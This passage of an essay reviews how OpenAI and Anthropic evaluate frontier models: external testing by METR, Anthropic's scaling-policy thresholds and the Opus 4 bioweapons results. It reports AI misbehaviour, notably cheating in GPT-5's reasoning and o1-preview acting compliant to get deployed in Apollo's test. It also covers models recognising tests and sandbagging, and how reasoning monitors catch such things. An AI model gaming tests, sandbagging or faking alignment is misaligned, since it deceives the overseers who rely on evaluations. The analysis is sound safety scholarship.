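OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 only partly met the objection. It required OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reached the "High" threshold before deploying it. It extended that requirement to models still in development only at the more severe "Critical" threshold.

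OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company gave some staff a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, so the company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. This supports METR's concern about internal use, but testing earlier, one of METR's remedies, would not have helped here because the existing tests could not detect these failures.

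### Changes from GPT-5 onwards

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, addressed some of the weaknesses of the o3 test. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July and reported preliminary results on 1 August. It also had access to the model's written reasoning, which it used AI to review. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that this review helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely and uncovered many cases of cheating.

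Such a review is useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer, and OpenAI had warned in the o1 card that it might not always do so. METR tested this with questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. When a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. This is good evidence that a review can reveal complex plans, which need a lot of reasoning, but weaker evidence that it can reveal simple acts that a model can carry out without writing anything down.

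METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. The answers made METR more confident that the capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. A company may know things about its model that outsiders could not discover in three weeks, such as whether its own staff have obtained better results. But the method depends on the company answering honestly and completely, and METR expected the method to need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

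OpenAI set out its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI gave some testers models with fewer safety restrictions and let several read the models' reasoning. It offered to pay all of them regardless of what they found, though some declined. Testers had to sign confidentiality agreements and get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviewed their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR's report on GPT-5 was among those it had approved.

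Evaluators with deeper access did not consistently get more time to test. METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days in April 2026.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI began to apply safety requirements earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, stated that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to meet for AI.

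OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a review before staff use a model and another before release. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access. Once staff begin using a model, OpenAI monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The review before staff use is close to the minimum METR asked for in January 2025.

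OpenAI also began letting outside evaluators work on its premises. Two days earlier, it had announced pilot assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication. The four groups are to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

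## Results close to the limit and models that recognise tests: Anthropic's Claude

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, in 2023, allowed for imprecise tests by including an evaluation margin, a gap between a model's test results and the capability threshold that requires stronger protections. If the margin is wide enough, moderate measurement errors won't hide that a model has crossed the threshold. But by May 2025, Anthropic's newest model was so close to the threshold for biological weapons that the company could no longer tell whether the model had crossed it.

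### The safety buffer of 2023

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods, so it rises with better techniques as well as larger training runs. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

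It aimed to make the tests give warning early, with a "safety buffer" of six times. Suppose a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of D. The tests should then trigger at D/6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches D/6 and sees no warning. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at

4 × D/6 = 2D/3

The tests now trigger, and the model would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. But the margin also had to cover any mistakes in elicitation. If poor elicitation hid the equivalent of more than a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute, a model could pass the threshold before the tests triggered.

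Anthropic described its trigger for autonomous abilities in detail. The tasks would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and passing half of them would trigger the response. A model would pass a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries, because developers could probably improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. Even with ten tries, a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try would fail the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Anthropic published no trigger for biological weapons because it was still working out with experts which abilities mattered.

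If a test triggered before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that nobody could "truly upper-bound" what a model can do.

### What changed in October 2024

To use the buffer, Anthropic had to predict how much a test score would rise with more compute, which it could not do with confidence. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, included on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic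 thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

Version 2.0, adopted that month, dropped the sixfold figure. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set a precise buffer size. Anthropic kept the fourfold compute interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed staff to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. It also stopped specifying tests in advance. Staff would instead write an "affirmative case", which used all the evidence to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

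Anthropic had little reason to keep a number it could not measure. But an outsider could have checked a result against a sixfold buffer, at least in principle, whereas "sufficiently far" has no fixed meaning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, now decided what counted as sufficiently far.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It gave Opus 4 the stronger ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before, and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The ASL-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

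In the models' system card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, where a poor enough result shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, where a good enough result shows that the model has crossed it. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people.

One such trial measured how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. A model's uplift is its group's average score divided by the internet-only group's.

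| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | concern above 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

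Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, the level that Anthropic considered acceptable. But with the internet-only group's baseline of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's average of 63%. The system card gives a range of 13 points either side of that average. The baseline was just as uncertain, and if it had been 20%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 under the same grading scheme, so most of the margin below 2.8 disappeared within one generation.

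Other results were mixed. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process. Yet every participant in the planning trial made critical errors, and no model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Several tests were no longer informative. Even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22.1% on a set of virology questions, so Anthropic called that test saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones.

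Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 had clearly improved on Sonnet 3.7, but it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes separate AI systems that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block help with such weapons. It also describes more than 100 security controls that protect the model's weights. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

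The decision to leave Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was less clear than it looked. The model scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was still below the rule-in threshold, but that is a weaker finding than a rule-out. The case for ASL-2 depended more on the planning trial, which used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4, and on Deloitte's view that the model was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

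### A policy that worked and a test that didn't

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. When the evidence became unclear, Anthropic added protections, as the policy required. By that standard, the policy worked without anyone having to settle how dangerous Opus 4 was.

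The tests still could not show how close a model was to a threshold, which was what Anthropic had intended them to do in 2023. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests of eight companies. They thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified because the tests showed so little. A poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous, because multiple-choice questions and written plans don't show whether an amateur could do the laboratory work. Ho and Berg also questioned the 5× line in the planning trial, because five times 25% is 125% and Anthropic had not said whether a score above 100% was possible.

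Caution also becomes harder at each level. Anthropic had spent months preparing the ASL-3 protections, so it could switch them on early. It had not yet defined the ASL-4 protections, so it could not have treated an unclear ASL-4 result the same way. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, described a more severe weapons threshold but left the matching protections for later. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the broken promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

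### Results without reasons

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had reviewed outside testers' access in 2024, examined the companies' own tests in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported results that often looked strong, then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion, and rarely said what result would have changed their minds. Anthropic did publish many of its thresholds.

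One of his examples was Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4 could carry out cyberattacks. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three simulated networks in the tests. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three, and said it had ruled out dangerous abilities. Readers can't tell how well Opus 4 did or what score would have been too high.

Nobody replied on behalf of a company in the comments on the post. Companies have a reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. Ho and Berg accepted this but noted that companies also left out harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores.

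Stein-Perlman added that he did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much. The Opus 4 case is evidence against this, because the results led Anthropic to deploy the model with protections it did not apply to Sonnet 4.

### From scores to judgement

The same difficulty then appeared in tests of whether models could automate AI research. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In one of its early-warning tests, written by METR, a model had to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. If fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, Anthropic could use the result to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or about 33%, and Anthropic retired the test. It still had evidence from harder tests and from a staff survey, in which every researcher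 agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's job.

The harder tests helped less with the next models. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold. In February 2026, it repeated that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", but it still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

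Anthropic did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report assesses whether a model might secretly undermine its developer's work and whether anyone would notice. In a trial report on Opus 4, the *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not consider those two points sufficient, so it also examined the most likely routes to harm one by one. Readers can dispute each step of such an argument more easily than they can dispute a bare score. But the argument depends partly on how the model behaved in tests, and that evidence is weaker if the model knew it was being tested.

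### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test of a dangerous ability. In 2023, Anthropic expected this problem at ASL-4, where a model might have "sufficient awareness to conceal its capabilities".

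More testing time doesn't solve the problem of models recognising tests. With an extra month, a tester can try better scaffolds and narrow the elicitation gap, but if the model can tell tests from real use, a thousand more runs only measure more precisely how it behaves in tests. Successes on dangerous tasks are still evidence of capability, whether or not the model recognised the test, but failures and good behaviour become doubtful, and ruling out a risk depends on them.

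Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, produced an early example with o1-preview. OpenAI described the experiment in the model's system card in September 2024. Apollo told the model to pursue economic growth above all and asked it to choose between strategies for a city. The model then found information suggesting that its developers would deploy it only if it did not put growth first. In some runs it reasoned that it had to be deployed to achieve its goal, and chose the strategy its developers wanted. Once told that it had been deployed, it switched to the strategy that maximised growth.

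The experiment shows that o1-preview could work out that behaving well before release would serve a goal, and behave accordingly. It doesn't show that the model had such a goal of its own, because Apollo had given it one and strongly emphasised it. Apollo did not believe o1-preview could scheme in ways that would lead to catastrophe.

A year later, models often recognised tests without any such hint. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. Apollo found such remarks in 58% of its test scenarios, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in those scenarios, but Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests.

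The two percentages come from different sets of scenarios, and they leave out cases where the model recognised a test but didn't write that down. Anthropic therefore also looked inside Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activity associated with the idea that a situation was fake, and suppressed them. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This is better evidence than the model's remarks alone, because it suggests that recognising a test affected what the model did.

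None of these findings shows that a model intended to deceive testers or hid a dangerous ability. Many test scenarios are contrived, and a model trained on large amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, may recognise them as tests. It might have behaved just as well without recognising them. But a developer who wants to use good behaviour in tests as evidence of safety has to show that the model would behave the same way outside them, and so far nobody has a reliable way to do that.

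### Two verdicts in February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that month, described a general "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and had more than 100 expert contributors.

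When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its policy on 24 February, it similarly wrote that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give "dispositive answers" about whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

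Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how someone might use them to cause harm, which protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant additional risks. This partly addresses METR's complaint in January 2025 that companies neglected the dangers models pose before release.

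The policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard whatever its competitors do. It argued that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

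This is a fair account of the difficulty, but the new policy drops the 2023 policy's unconditional promise to pause, which was meant to bind the company. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its main competitors are containing the risk and has not yet done as much itself. It has promised no delay in a close race with careless rivals, when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage. A later revision clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit. Siméon Campos's objection that every leading company can find a reason to stay ahead applies more strongly to the new policy than to the old one.

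Outside review could make up for some of this. The policy requires it only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions for themselves, and Anthropic's models did not meet that condition in February. METR still reviewed the first Risk Report's section on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned the use of survey evidence, because METR's own research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. The review took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether an argument is good enough to release a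 model.
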